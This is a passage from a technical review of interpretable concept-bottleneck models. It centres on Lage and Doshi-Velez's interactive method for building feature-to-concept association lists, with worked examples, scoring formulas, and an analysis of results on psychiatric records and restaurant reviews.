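Lage and Doshi-Velez expect concepts that a user has chosen to be more distinct than raw codes, which should reduce overlap. Using few concepts also makes the weights less sensitive to chance. A common guide is the number of events per variable, which Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo define as the size of the rarer outcome group divided by the number of quantities to estimate. Sidebotham and Jones suggest at least 10 to 15 events per variable. The psychiatric training data contain about 2,900 patients with the outcome. A model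 built on all 989 raw features therefore has about 3 events per quantity, while a model with four concepts and a bias has nearly 600.

A concept can even get a large weight without being related to the outcome. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example. One input is the signal plus some noise, and a second input is the noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the weights are 1 and −1, although the second input contains no signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that suppressors look relevant when judged by a linear model's weights. Something similar could happen in the psychiatric model. The list for female gender includes codes for childbirth, and a birth in hospital also switches on "hospital care". If only hospital stays other than births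 predicted the outcome, a negative weight on "female" could partly offset what births add through "hospital care".

A weight also doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the patient's circumstances. Setting hospital care to 0 shows exactly what the model would calculate, but keeping a patient away from the emergency department would not necessarily reduce the risk. *Reflection on modern methods* (Arnold, Davies and colleagues, 2020) discusses a model that predicts blood clots in cancer patients from the tumour site and D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood once clotting has begun. D-dimer is a useful predictor because it is a sign of clotting, not a cause. Similarly, a common comorbidity index gives negative weights to obesity and drug abuse, but those weights don't show that either protects patients.

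Arnold and colleagues advise against ranking the predictors in such a model, since the size and sign of each weight depend on the others. Yes-or-no concepts at least share a scale, unlike raw measurements. In Sidebotham and Jones's full model, the odds ratio is 1.04 for each year of age and 2.26 for having surgery other than a transplant, so an age difference of about 20 years matters as much as the type of surgery.

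How much a concept separates patients also depends on how many of them it applies to. A concept with a weight of 0.9 that applies to 2% of patients adds 0.9 to their scores and nothing to anyone else's. A concept with a weight of 0.4 that applies to half of patients adds less to each score but separates patients more across the hospital. The standard deviation of its contribution to the score is 0.20, against 0.13 for the rarer concept.

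### Keeping the sum short

Four concepts are few enough to read, and Lage and Doshi-Velez fit their prediction layer without any penalty on the weights. With dozens of concepts, the standard tool is the L1 penalty, which changes the quantity that the computer minimises to

prediction error + λ · (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_C|)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows by λ for each unit a weight moves away from zero, even when the weight is small. A concept that reduces the error by less than λ per unit of weight therefore keeps a weight of exactly zero and drops out of the sum. A penalty on squared weights grows very little near zero, so it shrinks weights but rarely removes them. In the study of blood clots, the researchers combined an L1 penalty with stepwise elimination to reduce twenty candidate predictors to two.

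A relevant concept can still have a weight of zero. In the overlap example, the penalty is the same for weights of 1.10 and 1.10 as for weights of 2.20 and 0, since both pairs add up to 2.20. The model can therefore put all the weight on anxiety and none on insomnia simply because the two overlap.

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, report that gradient descent, the step-by-step training method used for neural networks, does not reliably bring L1-penalised weights to exactly zero, so they removed the smallest weights after training. Their model for loan defaults multiplies powers of its features, which amounts to a weighted sum of the features' logarithms. Cutting it from 42 features to about seven barely changed its ability to pick out defaulters (0.886 before and 0.885 after, where guessing scores 0.10).

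For models with many output classes, such as bird species, researchers often limit the average number of non-zero weights per class. An average of five allows up to 1,000 weights across 200 species but only ten across two classes, so the same limit can leave a model that has few classes with very few concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) instead proposes counting how many concepts make up most of a decision, for example 95% of the total absolute contribution. For the patient in the example, hospital care accounts for 0.9 of 1.5, or 60%, which is below 95%, so the explanation needs both concepts.

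Models often stay accurate under such limits. In image models, *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) finds only slight overall gains in accuracy from allowing 50, 100 or all available concepts instead of 30. *AnyBottle* (2026) varies the number by image, using two concepts to recognise a gorilla, three for a boxer dog and more for harder pictures. This makes individual explanations short, but someone who has to approve the whole model must still check every concept that any image might use.

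Rounding the weights to whole-number points also simplifies the model. If each point stands for 0.3 on the log-odds scale, the invented weights become 2 points for anxiety, 1 for addiction and 3 for hospital care. The model predicts yes at 3 points or more. All eight combinations get the same yes or no as before. The only loss in the ranking is that hospital care alone now ties with anxiety plus addiction.

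Rounding doesn't always work well, so some methods search for whole-number weights directly. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), this search is hard because the weights have to be few, small and accurate at the same time. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) choose the weights to maximise net benefit, which weighs correctly flagged cases against false alarms.

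Simplifying a model can change its meaning, as happened with one of Lumadjeng and colleagues' fraud models. The original model gave a strength of 0.56 to the number of accounts sharing an internet address and 0.01 to the customer's sex. Their points system gives every feature it keeps between 1 and 5 points, so a ratio of 56 to 1 became 5 to 1. The simplest version only counts how many conditions hold, and its best cut-off required all four. That rule could never flag customers of one sex, even though sex had almost no influence on the original model.

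### What a weighted sum cannot express

In a weighted sum, hospital care adds the same 0.9 for everyone, so the model can't represent an *interaction*, where the effect of one concept depends on another. As an extreme example, suppose the outcome occurs in 75% of patients who have exactly one of two concepts and in 25% of those who have both or neither. If the four groups are equal in size, the best weights are both zero, and the model predicts 50% for everybody.

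Exceptions are a milder version of the same problem. The rule "hospital care raises the risk, unless the patient was there to give birth" needs a correction that applies only when both concepts are present. A negative weight on childbirth would also lower the score of women who gave birth at home.

The usual remedy is to add a concept, with its own weight, that is 1 only when both of the others are 1. The number of possible pairs grows from 6 for four concepts to 190 for twenty, so someone has to choose which to include. With few concepts, a simple way to look for missing interactions is to compare the predicted probability for each combination of concepts with the share of patients in that group who had the outcome. In the psychiatric data, four concepts give at most 16 groups to compare, though the rarer ones may contain too few patients to be informative.

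### Checklists, rule lists and curves

The prediction layer can also take other readable forms. The simplest is the "at least T of M" checklist, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. Makhija and colleagues note that once the items are chosen, its only parameter is T. For the example patient, "at least two of the three concepts" gives the same answers as the invented weights in seven of the eight cases, and differs only for patients with hospital care alone. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, 18 clinicians were told to assume that checklists and integer scores predicted equally well, and they judged the checklist easier to apply in 71% of comparisons.

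Across eight hospital prediction tasks, those checklists averaged an area under the curve of 0.71, against 0.72 for logistic regression. The method also built new items from the raw measurements, so this result doesn't show that weights are unnecessary. An earlier checklist method that could only choose among ready-made items averaged 0.62. A checklist can also give a measurement extra weight by using it in more than one item. For example, a checklist for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis gives one point if lung function is at or below 50% of the predicted value and another if it is at or below 30%. Two points mean high risk, so a patient at 25% is high-risk on lung function alone.

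A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the prediction. It handles exceptions well, as in "if childbirth, predict low risk; otherwise, if hospital care, predict high risk". But a reader can't judge the fourth rule without remembering that the first three did not apply.

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared weights with decision trees, which are branching rules, by asking 340 people to predict a model's answers from six attributes. Weights helped most with predicting wine quality, where the effects of the attributes roughly added up. Rules helped most with predicting whether mushrooms were edible, where the effects were not additive. People found rules harder to use from memory. In interviews with 24 students before the study, some estimated the weighted sum by comparing only the few largest contributions, which became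 difficult when the total was near zero. The example patient's score of −0.1 after the correction is such a case. But the sum should be easier here, because yes-or-no concepts don't require the multiplication that those students had to do.

A model can replace each weight with a curve that shows how a concept's contribution changes with its value, and still add up the contributions. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) describes neural additive models, in which a small neural network produces each curve. A reader can inspect the curves one by one, but *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) distinguishes this from working through the whole model by hand, which is harder when the curves are complicated. For a concept that is always 0 or 1, a curve has only two points and is equivalent to a weight. Curves are worthwhile when a concept can take many values,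 such as the number of anxiety codes or a patient's age, and a reader wants to check whether the risk rises steadily or levels off.

Readers also prefer different formats. Lumadjeng and colleagues showed 36 people several versions of their financial models without revealing how accurate each was, and compared the preferences of 34 by professional background. Respondents who worked in finance or risk chose a plain sentence listing which features should be high or low in 57% of cases, and a points system or checklist in 29%. AI researchers chose a points system or checklist in 72% of cases.

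## How the associations are learned from a person's yes and no answers

The data cannot determine which features fit the meaning of a concept, so Lage and Doshi-Velez ask the user about one association at a time. The psychiatric table has 3,956 cells, so most of their algorithm is for choosing a few useful questions.

### The procedure

1. The user names the concepts and gives one feature for each, its *seed*. The seed for "anxiety" might be the code for generalised anxiety.
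2. The program fits the prediction layer f to these one-feature concepts.
3. The program picks a feature that it has not yet considered for the current concept and asks whether it belongs there.
4. If the user says yes, the program puts a 1 in the table and refits f. If the user says no, the table stays as it is. The program stores the answer either way and does not ask about that pair again.
5. After a fixed number of proposals (ten per concept in the main experiments), the program moves on to the next concept.

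Seeds should be easy to find, because clinicians usually know which conditions matter for a prediction and can name a typical code or two. Remembering the many less common codes and drugs is harder, so the program helps with that. It finishes one concept before starting the next so that the user doesn't have to switch back and forth. The candidates also include a dummy feature that stands for leaving the concept unchanged, and when the program selects it, the user isn't asked a question.

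The program also assumes that each seed belongs only to its own concept, so with four concepts, each concept's list starts with one yes and three nos. The program never proposes a seed for a second concept, but any other feature can be associated with several concepts.

The user approved every association in the final table, either by choosing it as a seed or by answering yes to it later. Refitting f changes the weights but not the lists. The user can therefore stop at any point and still have a table of approved entries.

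The resulting table may not be the best one the user would have accepted. The program adds one feature at a time and never removes any, so an early choice can make a better combination harder to find. The published algorithm also has no step for taking back an answer, so a feature accepted by mistake stays on the list unless someone deletes it by hand, and one rejected by mistake stays off.

### Scoring a candidate by its effect on the predictions

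A good proposal would improve the predictions and is likely to get a yes. The program scores each candidate on both. The *predictive score* is the task accuracy that the model would have with the feature on the list:

predictive score of feature i for concept j = accuracy of f(g(x)) with A_ij set to 1

The weights in f stay fixed during this trial, because refitting them for every candidate would take too long. On the restaurant data, computing one proposal took about two seconds on a single processor core. Lage and Doshi-Velez compare this with an earlier study of interactive topic models, where people could not complete their task when updates took more than ten seconds.

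Keeping f fixed can hide how useful a feature is. With the invented weights from the worked example, switching on anxiety changes the yes-or-no prediction only for patients who have addiction but no hospital care, whose score crosses zero, from −0.3 to 0.3. The program would therefore evaluate every candidate for the anxiety list only by its effect on that group.

If a concept's weight is close to zero, no candidate changes any prediction, so they all tie. Lage and Doshi-Velez saw these ties when they seeded a concept with a feature that had little to do with the outcome. They dropped several seeds that often caused them, and they expect real users to check that their concepts and seeds are predictive before starting.

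### Scoring a candidate by the likely answer

The *acceptance score* estimates how likely the user is to say yes, based on the user's answers about similar features. Two features are similar if they tend to occur in the same patients' records. Lage and Doshi-Velez measure this with the Jaccard similarity, which in its simplest form is

J = number of patients with both features / number of patients with at least one of them

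If 300 patients take lorazepam, 200 take alprazolam and 100 of them take both, then 400 take at least one and the similarity is 0.25.

To spread the answers from one feature to another, Lage and Doshi-Velez use a Gaussian random field. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, proposed this model for labelling a large collection when only a few items have labels. Each item i gets a value v_i, which is fixed at 0 or 1 if the item has a label. Each pair of items has a link with a weight w_ij, which is larger the more similar they are. The model then assigns an "energy" to every possible set of values:

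E(v) = ½ · sum over i and j of w_ij · (v_i − v_j)²

probability of v = e^(−β·E(v)) / Z

Here β is a positive constant and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The energy is high when similar items have different values, and the minus sign makes such assignments improbable.

Lage and Doshi-Velez's printed formula lacks that minus sign. It gives the score as exp(½ · sum of J · (difference between answers)²), which is largest when a yes would contradict the user's answers about similar features. Taken literally, it would favour the features most like those that the user has just rejected. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the text around the formula describes the opposite behaviour. The intended formula is presumably

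acceptance score = exp(−½ · sum over answered features i′ of J(i, i′) · (a_i − a_i′)²)

where a is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a_i is the answer being considered for the candidate.

Zhu and colleagues show that the most probable values follow a simple rule: each unlabelled item takes the average of its neighbours' values, weighted by similarity. If only the features that the user has already judged count as neighbours, the estimate for a candidate is

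similarity to accepted features / (similarity to accepted features + similarity to rejected features)

Suppose the user has accepted generalised anxiety and lorazepam for the anxiety list and rejected other insomnia. With some invented similarities, the estimates for alprazolam and for zolpidem, a sleeping pill, are:

| Candidate | Similarity to generalised anxiety (yes) | Similarity to lorazepam (yes) | Similarity to other insomnia (no) | Estimate |
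|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alprazolam | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.65 = 0.85 |
| Zolpidem | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 |

The program would choose alprazolam. With the candidate's answer set to yes, the printed formula gives the wrong order, with 1.05 for alprazolam and 1.16 for zolpidem. In the full field, features without an answer also pass on values. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a random walk that starts at an unlabelled item and keeps moving to similar ones. The item's value is the probability that the walk reaches a yes before a no.

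The similarity measure works best when related features occur in the same records. Lage and Doshi-Velez think this is a reasonable assumption because doctors use synonymous codes more or less interchangeably over a patient's history. The measure may work less well for drugs that replace each other. A patient who takes alprazolam has little reason to take lorazepam too, so the two could get a low similarity score even though both treat anxiety.

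### Combining the scores

The program keeps the k candidates with the highest predictive scores and proposes the one with the highest acceptance score. The acceptance score would have no influence if k were 1, and would alone decide the proposal if k equaled the number of features. Lage and Doshi-Velez set k in advance to 5% of the features, or about 49 of the 989 psychiatric codes, because tuning it would require reference concepts, which a real user would not have.

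An experiment with artificial data illustrates the need for both scores. Each concept depends on two pairs of features. The features within a pair agree about 90% of the time, but the pairs are unrelated, much as type 1 and type 2 diabetes affect different groups of patients. Two of the concepts also have a similar effect on the outcome. A simulated user accepts exactly the right features, and the program may make four proposals per concept.

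| Rule for choosing proposals | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 0.994 | 0.990 |
| Predictive score only | 0.978 | 0.966 |
| Acceptance score only | 0.892 | 0.858 |

Using only the acceptance score, the program quickly finds the seed's partner, because the two nearly always occur together. After that, it has to guess, because the concept's other pair is no more similar to the seed than the features of any other concept are.

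With the predictive score alone, the program first proposes a feature from the other pair, because that feature switches the concept on for the most new examples. Next it proposes a feature that belongs to another concept with a similar effect on the outcome. The user says no, but the program can't learn from this and proposes that feature's partner. The fourth proposal completes the other pair, so the program has none left for the seed's own partner. With both scores, a single "no" steers the program away from the wrong pair.

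In these data, leaving out the seed's partner gives the wrong concept value for about 3% of examples, while leaving out the whole second pair does so for about 22%, which is why the acceptance score does so much worse on its own. Lage and Doshi-Velez designed the data to have these properties, which they expect to find in real records, so the experiment shows how the two scores complement each other but not how often the problem arises in practice.

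### Why ask about features instead of patients

People usually teach a program a concept by labeling cases, for example by marking which patients have anxiety. Judging a feature is quicker than labeling a case. In a user study that Lage and Doshi-Velez cite, eight people took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to judge a document. A feature label can also give more information, because one yes to lorazepam sets the concept for every patient who takes it.

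*Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria* (Druck, Mann and McCallum, 2008) measured how much time people save by labelling words instead of documents, and how accurate the resulting classifiers are. In one of the more striking comparisons, the task was to separate messages about IBM-type computers from messages about Macs. One minute of labelling words produced a classifier that was right 80% of the time, compared with 77% after ten minutes of labelling messages. Three people took part. Across all their tasks, labelling a word was 3.7 times faster than labelling a document, and the final accuracy was one percentage point higher with labelled words.

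The gap is probably larger for medical records, where labelling a case means reviewing a chart, though a code such as "other specified counselling" may take more thought than the word "hockey". At 2.8 seconds per question, a user could answer ten proposals for each of four concepts in under two minutes, and a psychiatrist could check all 3,956 cells in about three hours. The proposals therefore save time, but checking every cell is possible for a table of this size.

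The people in these experiments judged whether a word would help to tell two classes apart, not whether it fitted the meaning of a concept. They also said yes freely. Druck and colleagues compared the answers with a reference list of useful words and found that people had labelled nearly all the words on it, but only 62% of their labels matched it. The list was deliberately strict, and many of the extra words were moderately relevant. A classifier that learns a weight for each word can give such words little influence, but in an OR a single weak feature is enough to switch the concept on.

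### When a reasonable yes makes the concept worse

Lage and Doshi-Velez do not establish how often a user would accept a feature that makes the concept worse, because their simulated user never makes a mistake.

It can happen even when the user's medical knowledge is sound. As in the insomnia example, a new feature changes the concept only for patients who have no other feature on the list, so adding it raises concept accuracy only if more than half of those patients have the concept. Suppose 500 patients take lorazepam and 420 of them have anxiety, so the drug looks like excellent evidence. But 400 of the 500 also have another feature on the anxiety list, and 380 of those 400 have anxiety. For the other 100, lorazepam is the only listed feature, and just 40 of them have anxiety, so adding it corrects the concept for 40 patients and makes it wrong for 60.

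The user sees only the drug's name and can't know about those 100 patients. The risk grows as the list gets longer, because the clear cases are already covered and each new feature adds mostly doubtful ones. Reading a few of the newly affected charts before accepting a feature would help, and would bring back only a little of the work that feature questions are meant to avoid.

Words can also predict the opposite of what people expect. Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of "problems", which predicts a positive opinion in product reviews, perhaps because people write "no problems". Someone building a concept called "complaints" would probably accept the word.

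The most direct test of people's choices is *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019), which asked people to add or remove words and phrases in models that classify texts as positive or negative. In one experiment, 25 machine learning practitioners saw how each change affected the model's performance and could adjust it as they went. On average, their changes did not improve the final model's predictions on new texts, and the effect of any one person's choices looked largely random. Simulations with other datasets, learning methods and amounts of training data gave the same result. Human choices helped in a few extreme settings, where the models were poor to begin with.

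In another experiment, 100 crowd workers made similar decisions under controlled conditions. What they already knew about the words influenced their choices more than the reported change in performance did, though both had an effect.

These results are weaker evidence against Lage and Doshi-Velez's method than they may seem. Wu and colleagues asked people to improve the predictions, whereas Lage and Doshi-Velez ask only about meaning and leave prediction to the program. If people rely mainly on what they know about a word, they are giving the method the information it needs. The method's users also don't see the accuracy figures, so they can't adjust their answers to raise them.

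The program ranks about a thousand candidate features by their accuracy on one set of records, so some will reach the top by luck. If such a feature seems plausible, the user will say yes to it. Wu and colleagues keep a separate set of texts for the final check so that these features don't inflate the reported accuracy. Anyone who builds an association table should likewise keep a separate set of patients.

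### Offering several complete sets of concepts

In Lage and Doshi-Velez's method, the user has to name the concepts before the program can start. Brown and colleagues' method doesn't require this. It finds several sets of concepts, because quite different concepts can predict an outcome equally well, and lets an expert choose a set that makes sense. It draws many candidate models at random, favouring those that fit the data, and discards any below a chosen accuracy. It then builds a varied shortlist by starting with one candidate and repeatedly adding the one that differs most from those already chosen.

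They first tested the method on artificial data with seven valid sets of concepts. A shortlist of 20 contained six of the seven, but only one when the method used another common measure of the difference between candidates. In the intensive-care data described earlier, a shortlist of whole sets had the correct set among its first three proposals. The four of five concepts mentioned earlier came from a shortlist of 20 single concepts.

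The expert can also keep one good concept and ask for others to go with it. This worked perfectly on the artificial data. On the intensive-care data, the method found only one or two of the four remaining concepts when the concept for breathing rate was fixed. In these tests, a computer took the place of the expert and compared the proposals with known definitions.

Here the expert has to approve a whole concept and work out what to call it. This is manageable when a concept is a weighted sum of five vital signs, but a weighted sum of 989 codes would be hard to interpret, which is the problem concepts were supposed to solve.

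### Language models as a source of proposals

A language model can suggest associations from the names of features, without data on which features occur together. For example, it could link lorazepam and alprazolam as related drugs even if no patient in the data takes both.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort features into named groups. The features are patterns of activity inside another language model, each with a short written description, and an attribution graph shows how they contributed to an answer. Sorting one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. The language model proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and then merges or removes groups. This costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph.

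To test the groups, Patel, Zhang and Hu asked a language model to pick out which of ten features belonged to a described group. It succeeded for 81% of the automatic groups that were similar in size to human ones, and for 67% of the human groups. Another test used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which the answering model should handle by first identifying Texas. The automatic groups included one for the intermediate place in 97 of 100 cases. But in arithmetic problems, the group names were too broad to capture the known steps of the calculation.

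The first result is weaker than it looks, because the judge was a language model and may prefer the groups that language models tend to make. Other judges gave the same result, but they were language models too. The test with capitals has better support. Strengthening the group for the intermediate place made the correct answer more likely, and suppressing it made the answer less likely, so these groups correspond to something the model uses. The sorting also depends on the question. In a question about Dallas, Texas may have its own group while nearby states share one, so Patel and colleagues produce a new set of lists for each graph instead of one table that a person could approve once.

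For ordinary tables, a language model can write the definition of a group from the column names. *Zero-Shot Tabular Learning via Hypergraph Reasoning with LLMs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses rules such as "insulin above 150 and body mass index above 30" as evidence of diabetes. Other rules define groups of similar patients, and each patient's label then moves towards the labels of the others in the group, much as answers spread in a Gaussian random field. The number of requests to the language model doesn't grow with the number of patients. Without any labelled cases, the method predicted more accurately than comparable methods across nine datasets.

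People can read these rules, which include the cut-offs and AND conditions that a plain association table lacks. But Lee and colleagues call the labels from the rules noisy. They also found that a group could improve one rule's results and harm another's, even though both rules looked sensible. They therefore give each group a different weight for each rule, based on the method's own most confident predictions. This improves accuracy but makes the final prediction much harder to work out by hand.

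*FeatEHR-LLM* (2026) applies the approach to hospital records. A language model reads a description of the dataset, not the patients' records, and writes code that computes new features. These features gave the best average results on seven of eight intensive-care prediction tasks. The paper recommends expert review before clinical use because the language model can produce faulty logic.

### What is lost when a language model gives the approval

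A language model that only proposes associations does little harm, because the user can reject a bad suggestion by answering one question. It could replace or supplement the acceptance score, and the user would still have to approve every entry.

If the language model also gives the answers, that guarantee no longer holds. A language model's yes is evidence of how people generally use a concept's name, but a particular user may understand it differently. Sleep problems are a recognised symptom of generalised anxiety, so a language model could reasonably put "other insomnia" on the anxiety list, even if the user, a psychiatrist, would reject it.

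The user also can no longer rely on f alone to interpret the model, because that depends on having checked the lists. A second language model is a poor substitute for that check, since it may have learned the same mistaken association from similar texts. The user can restore the guarantee by reading the finished lists and deleting whatever seems wrong. The psychiatric table has a little over 110 entries to read, which would take about five minutes at the speed at which people judged single words. The features that the language model wrongly left out would still be missing, and finding them would require checking the other 3,800 cells.

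## Results on restaurant reviews and psychiatric records

Lage and Doshi-Velez tested their method on two prediction tasks with real data, but a program answered the questions in place of a user. The restaurant data come from Yelp and describe 7,496 restaurants by how often each of 1,228 words occurs in their reviews. The task is to tell good restaurants, which average at least 4 stars, from bad ones, which average at most 2. The psychiatric task is to predict from 989 codes which of 9,802 patients with depression will receive an atypical antipsychotic within a year of their first antidepressant. Lage and Doshi-Velez made the two outcomes equally common in each dataset, so random guessing is right half the time.

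They wrote the reference lists by hand, with advice from a psychiatrist on the medical ones. The restaurant concepts are "mention of service" (23 words), "positive ambiance" (16) and "positive food texture" (9). The psychiatric concepts are anxiety (11 codes), addiction (13), hospital or emergency care (19) and female gender (about 70). For each concept, a run began with one randomly chosen seed and allowed ten proposals. The simulated user accepted proposed features that were on the reference list and rejected the rest. The results are averages over 25 runs with different seeds, measured on the 20% of the data held out for testing.

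| Method | Task accuracy, restaurants | Concept accuracy, restaurants | Task accuracy, patients | Concept accuracy, patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association lists | 0.780 | 0.707 | 0.606 | 0.778 |
| Concepts learned from labelled cases | 0.753 | 0.612 | 0.581 | 0.598 |
| Topic model with anchor words | 0.811 | 0.596 | 0.611 | 0.648 |
| Sparse regression on raw features | 0.696 | – | 0.588 | – |
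| Small neural network | 0.909 | – | 0.635 | – |
| Random forest | 0.935 | – | 0.670 | – |

The association lists match the reference concepts far better than the two rival concept methods do, but they predict less well than the random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees. They trail the forest by 15.5 percentage points on restaurants and 6.4 on patients. However, they keep about the same share of the forest's improvement over a coin toss in both cases, 64% on restaurants and 62% on patients.

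Small differences on the psychiatric task may be due to chance. The sparse regression has a standard error of zero across runs, which suggests that every run used the same test patients and that the published standard errors reflect the choice of seeds but not of patients. With about 1,960 test patients, an accuracy near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.011 from sampling alone. The topic model's lead of 0.005 over the association lists is less than half of that, and the lists' lead of 0.018 over the sparse regression isn't much larger than it.

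### Why the lists miss cases but never invent them

The simulated user makes no mistakes, and this limits the errors that the concepts can make. Let A* be the reference table and A the learned one. Every seed comes from A*, and the user accepts only features that are in A*, so

A_ij ≤ A*_ij for every feature i and concept j

The counts x_i are never negative, so the learned total can't exceed the reference total:

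A_1j·x_1 + … + A_Dj·x_D ≤ A*_1j·x_1 + … + A*_Dj·x_D

If the learned total reaches 1, the reference total does too, so a learned concept can be off when the reference concept is on, but never the reverse. For example, a patient whose only sign of anxiety is alprazolam gets a 0 for anxiety until alprazolam is added to the list.

All the concept errors in the first row of the table are thus missed cases. They make up 29.3% of the concept values for restaurants and 22.2% for patients. Some misses were unavoidable, because a seed and ten proposals can give a list of at most 11 features, and five of the seven reference lists are longer.

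Each accepted feature therefore leaves concept accuracy the same or raises it. Lage and Doshi-Velez also report that the number of positive concept values in the test set grew substantially with the number of proposals, and more than doubled from the seeds in the psychiatric data. They see this as a gain in coverage, since the concepts now recognise patients whose doctors use different codes for the same condition. That is a real benefit, but it isn't additional evidence that the concepts are accurate. When no positive value can be false, every new one corrects a miss, so the growth in coverage is the same result as the rise in concept accuracy.

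Real users would sometimes accept a wrong feature, and the guarantee would then fail. Also, if a code on the reference list is misleading, as 721.0 seems to be for female gender, the experiment still counts the resulting concept values as correct.

Concept accuracy is also hard to judge without knowing how common each concept is. If each listed word occurs for 10% of restaurants, independently of the others, as assumed earlier, the reference concepts would be on for about 91%, 81% and 61% of restaurants. A model that always answered yes would then have a concept accuracy of about 78%, higher than the method's 70.7%, but would be useless for prediction. Lage and Doshi-Velez don't report the actual shares, which could be lower or higher.

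### How fair the comparisons are

The association lists beat the sparse regression on restaurant reviews by 8.4 points, but Lage and Doshi-Velez limited that regression to about as many weights as there were concepts, so it could use only about three words. The lists could draw on as many as 31. The comparison is reasonable for a reader who has already approved the lists and wants to look at only three weights. It doesn't show that concepts predict better than raw features, because a regression on 31 words might have done as well or better.

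The topic model predicted better on restaurants, by 3.1 points. Lage and Doshi-Velez suggest that topic models suit text. The topic model also had an advantage because it passed probabilities to the prediction layer instead of zeros and ones. Its topic for service gave the most weight to "managers", "pull", "standing", "bought" and "issues", which seems closer to a topic about complaints. That could explain both its higher task accuracy and its lower concept accuracy. The result also depended on the set-up, since a second version of the topic model reached only 0.71 on restaurants.

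The method that learns from labelled cases started at a disadvantage. Lage and Doshi-Velez gave it every case containing the seed as a positive example and one randomly chosen case as a negative. A restaurant concept therefore had at least about 450 positive examples and one negative. Unless the training compensated for this imbalance, the classifier had little chance to learn when a concept is absent. The program then chose further cases for their effect on task accuracy, which doesn't necessarily improve the concepts. However, the experiment favoured this method by comparing numbers of answers, since a person takes longer to judge a case than a feature.

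The comparison also favored the lists because the reference concepts are themselves ORs of listed features, the same form that the association table uses. The other two methods use a weighted sum or a topic, which can only approximate such a concept. If clinicians had defined the concepts by reading charts, the lists' lead in concept accuracy might have been smaller.

The choice of seeds also helped. The author who wrote the reference lists selected the candidate seeds from them and dropped several poor ones. A clinician with less experience with the method might start from worse seeds.

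### Choosing proposals well, and choosing features by hand

Lage and Doshi-Velez tested how the program combines its predictive and acceptance scores by comparing their method with versions that used only one score, used longer or shorter shortlists, or applied the two scores in the opposite order. Seven of the eight versions that combined the scores had higher task accuracy than either single-score version. The eighth, which shortlisted a quarter of all features, was about as accurate as the single-score versions.

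Using the acceptance score alone produced the most accepted features but much lower task and concept accuracy than the combination. This score favours features that occur together with those already on the list, so adding them switches the concept on for few new cases. The share of proposals a user accepts is therefore a poor measure of how well the method works.

Lage and Doshi-Velez also simulated a user who builds the lists without help by adding random features from the reference lists. On the psychiatric data, this user needed up to about 50 features per concept to overtake the program's ten proposals. Only the list for female gender is that long, so by then the other three lists were complete and the model contained more than 90 codes, compared with at most 44 for the program.

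On the restaurant reviews, the random lists had much lower task accuracy than the program, regardless of their length. The program avoids proposing words that evidently belong to a concept but make the predictions worse. Leaving these words out helps accuracy but can distort the concept. In the restaurant run with the highest concept accuracy, the learned list for "mention of service" contains only the word "reservation". Restaurants that take reservations probably have better ratings than those with a cashier. If so, adding "cashier" would have lowered task accuracy once "reservation" had given the concept a positive weight.

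Every entry on that list is correct, so the list passes Lage and Doshi-Velez's test for an intuitive concept. But a reader who sees a positive weight on "mention of service" would conclude that good restaurants get more comments about their staff, when the model has only learned something about reservations. A user could catch this by seeing how short the list is, but the experiment could not because its simulated user judged only the features that the program proposed.

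### Where the accuracy goes

Having only three concepts explains little of the gap on restaurants. Lage and Doshi-Velez gave the small neural network one hidden layer with as many units as there were concepts, so on restaurants it also had to reduce 1,228 words to three numbers. It was still right 90.9% of the time. However, the network's three numbers can take any value between 0 and 1, each can draw on every word, and none needs to have a meaning.

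| | Restaurants | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| From association lists to small network | 12.9 points | 2.9 points |
| From small network to random forest | 2.6 points | 3.5 points |
| Total loss | 15.5 points | 6.4 points |

Part of the loss comes from the yes-or-no values. With three concepts, the model can make only eight different predictions. The restaurant data also pool all the reviews of a restaurant, so one "cozy" in 500 reviews has the same effect as 50. A restaurant with many reviews is likely to have at least one match for every concept, so the concepts partly measure how many reviews it has. This loss looks avoidable, because the model could instead use the share of reviews that contain a listed word. A person could still check the list and calculate the share by hand.

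Incomplete lists reduce accuracy less than one might expect. Completing them would probably raise task accuracy a little on the patient records, since the random lists eventually did better than the program's, but would lower it on the restaurant reviews. For the reviews, it might be better to split a concept whose words affect the prediction in different directions, for example into "table service" and "counter service". The user could then complete both lists without mixing up their effects, and would have only one more weight to read.

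The choice of concepts probably matters most on the restaurant reviews. None of the three concepts covers price, taste or complaints, and "mention of service" doesn't distinguish praise from criticism. Lage and Doshi-Velez suggest starting from concepts that are more predictive as well as intuitive. The method of Brown and colleagues is similar in that it shows an expert only sets of concepts that predict well. They did not try it on the restaurant or psychiatric data, so how much accuracy it would recover there is unknown.

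Some of the loss will probably remain, because a random forest can combine weak evidence from hundreds of words that have no common meaning, which a model that uses only named concepts cannot do.

### Transparent and opaque models on other tables

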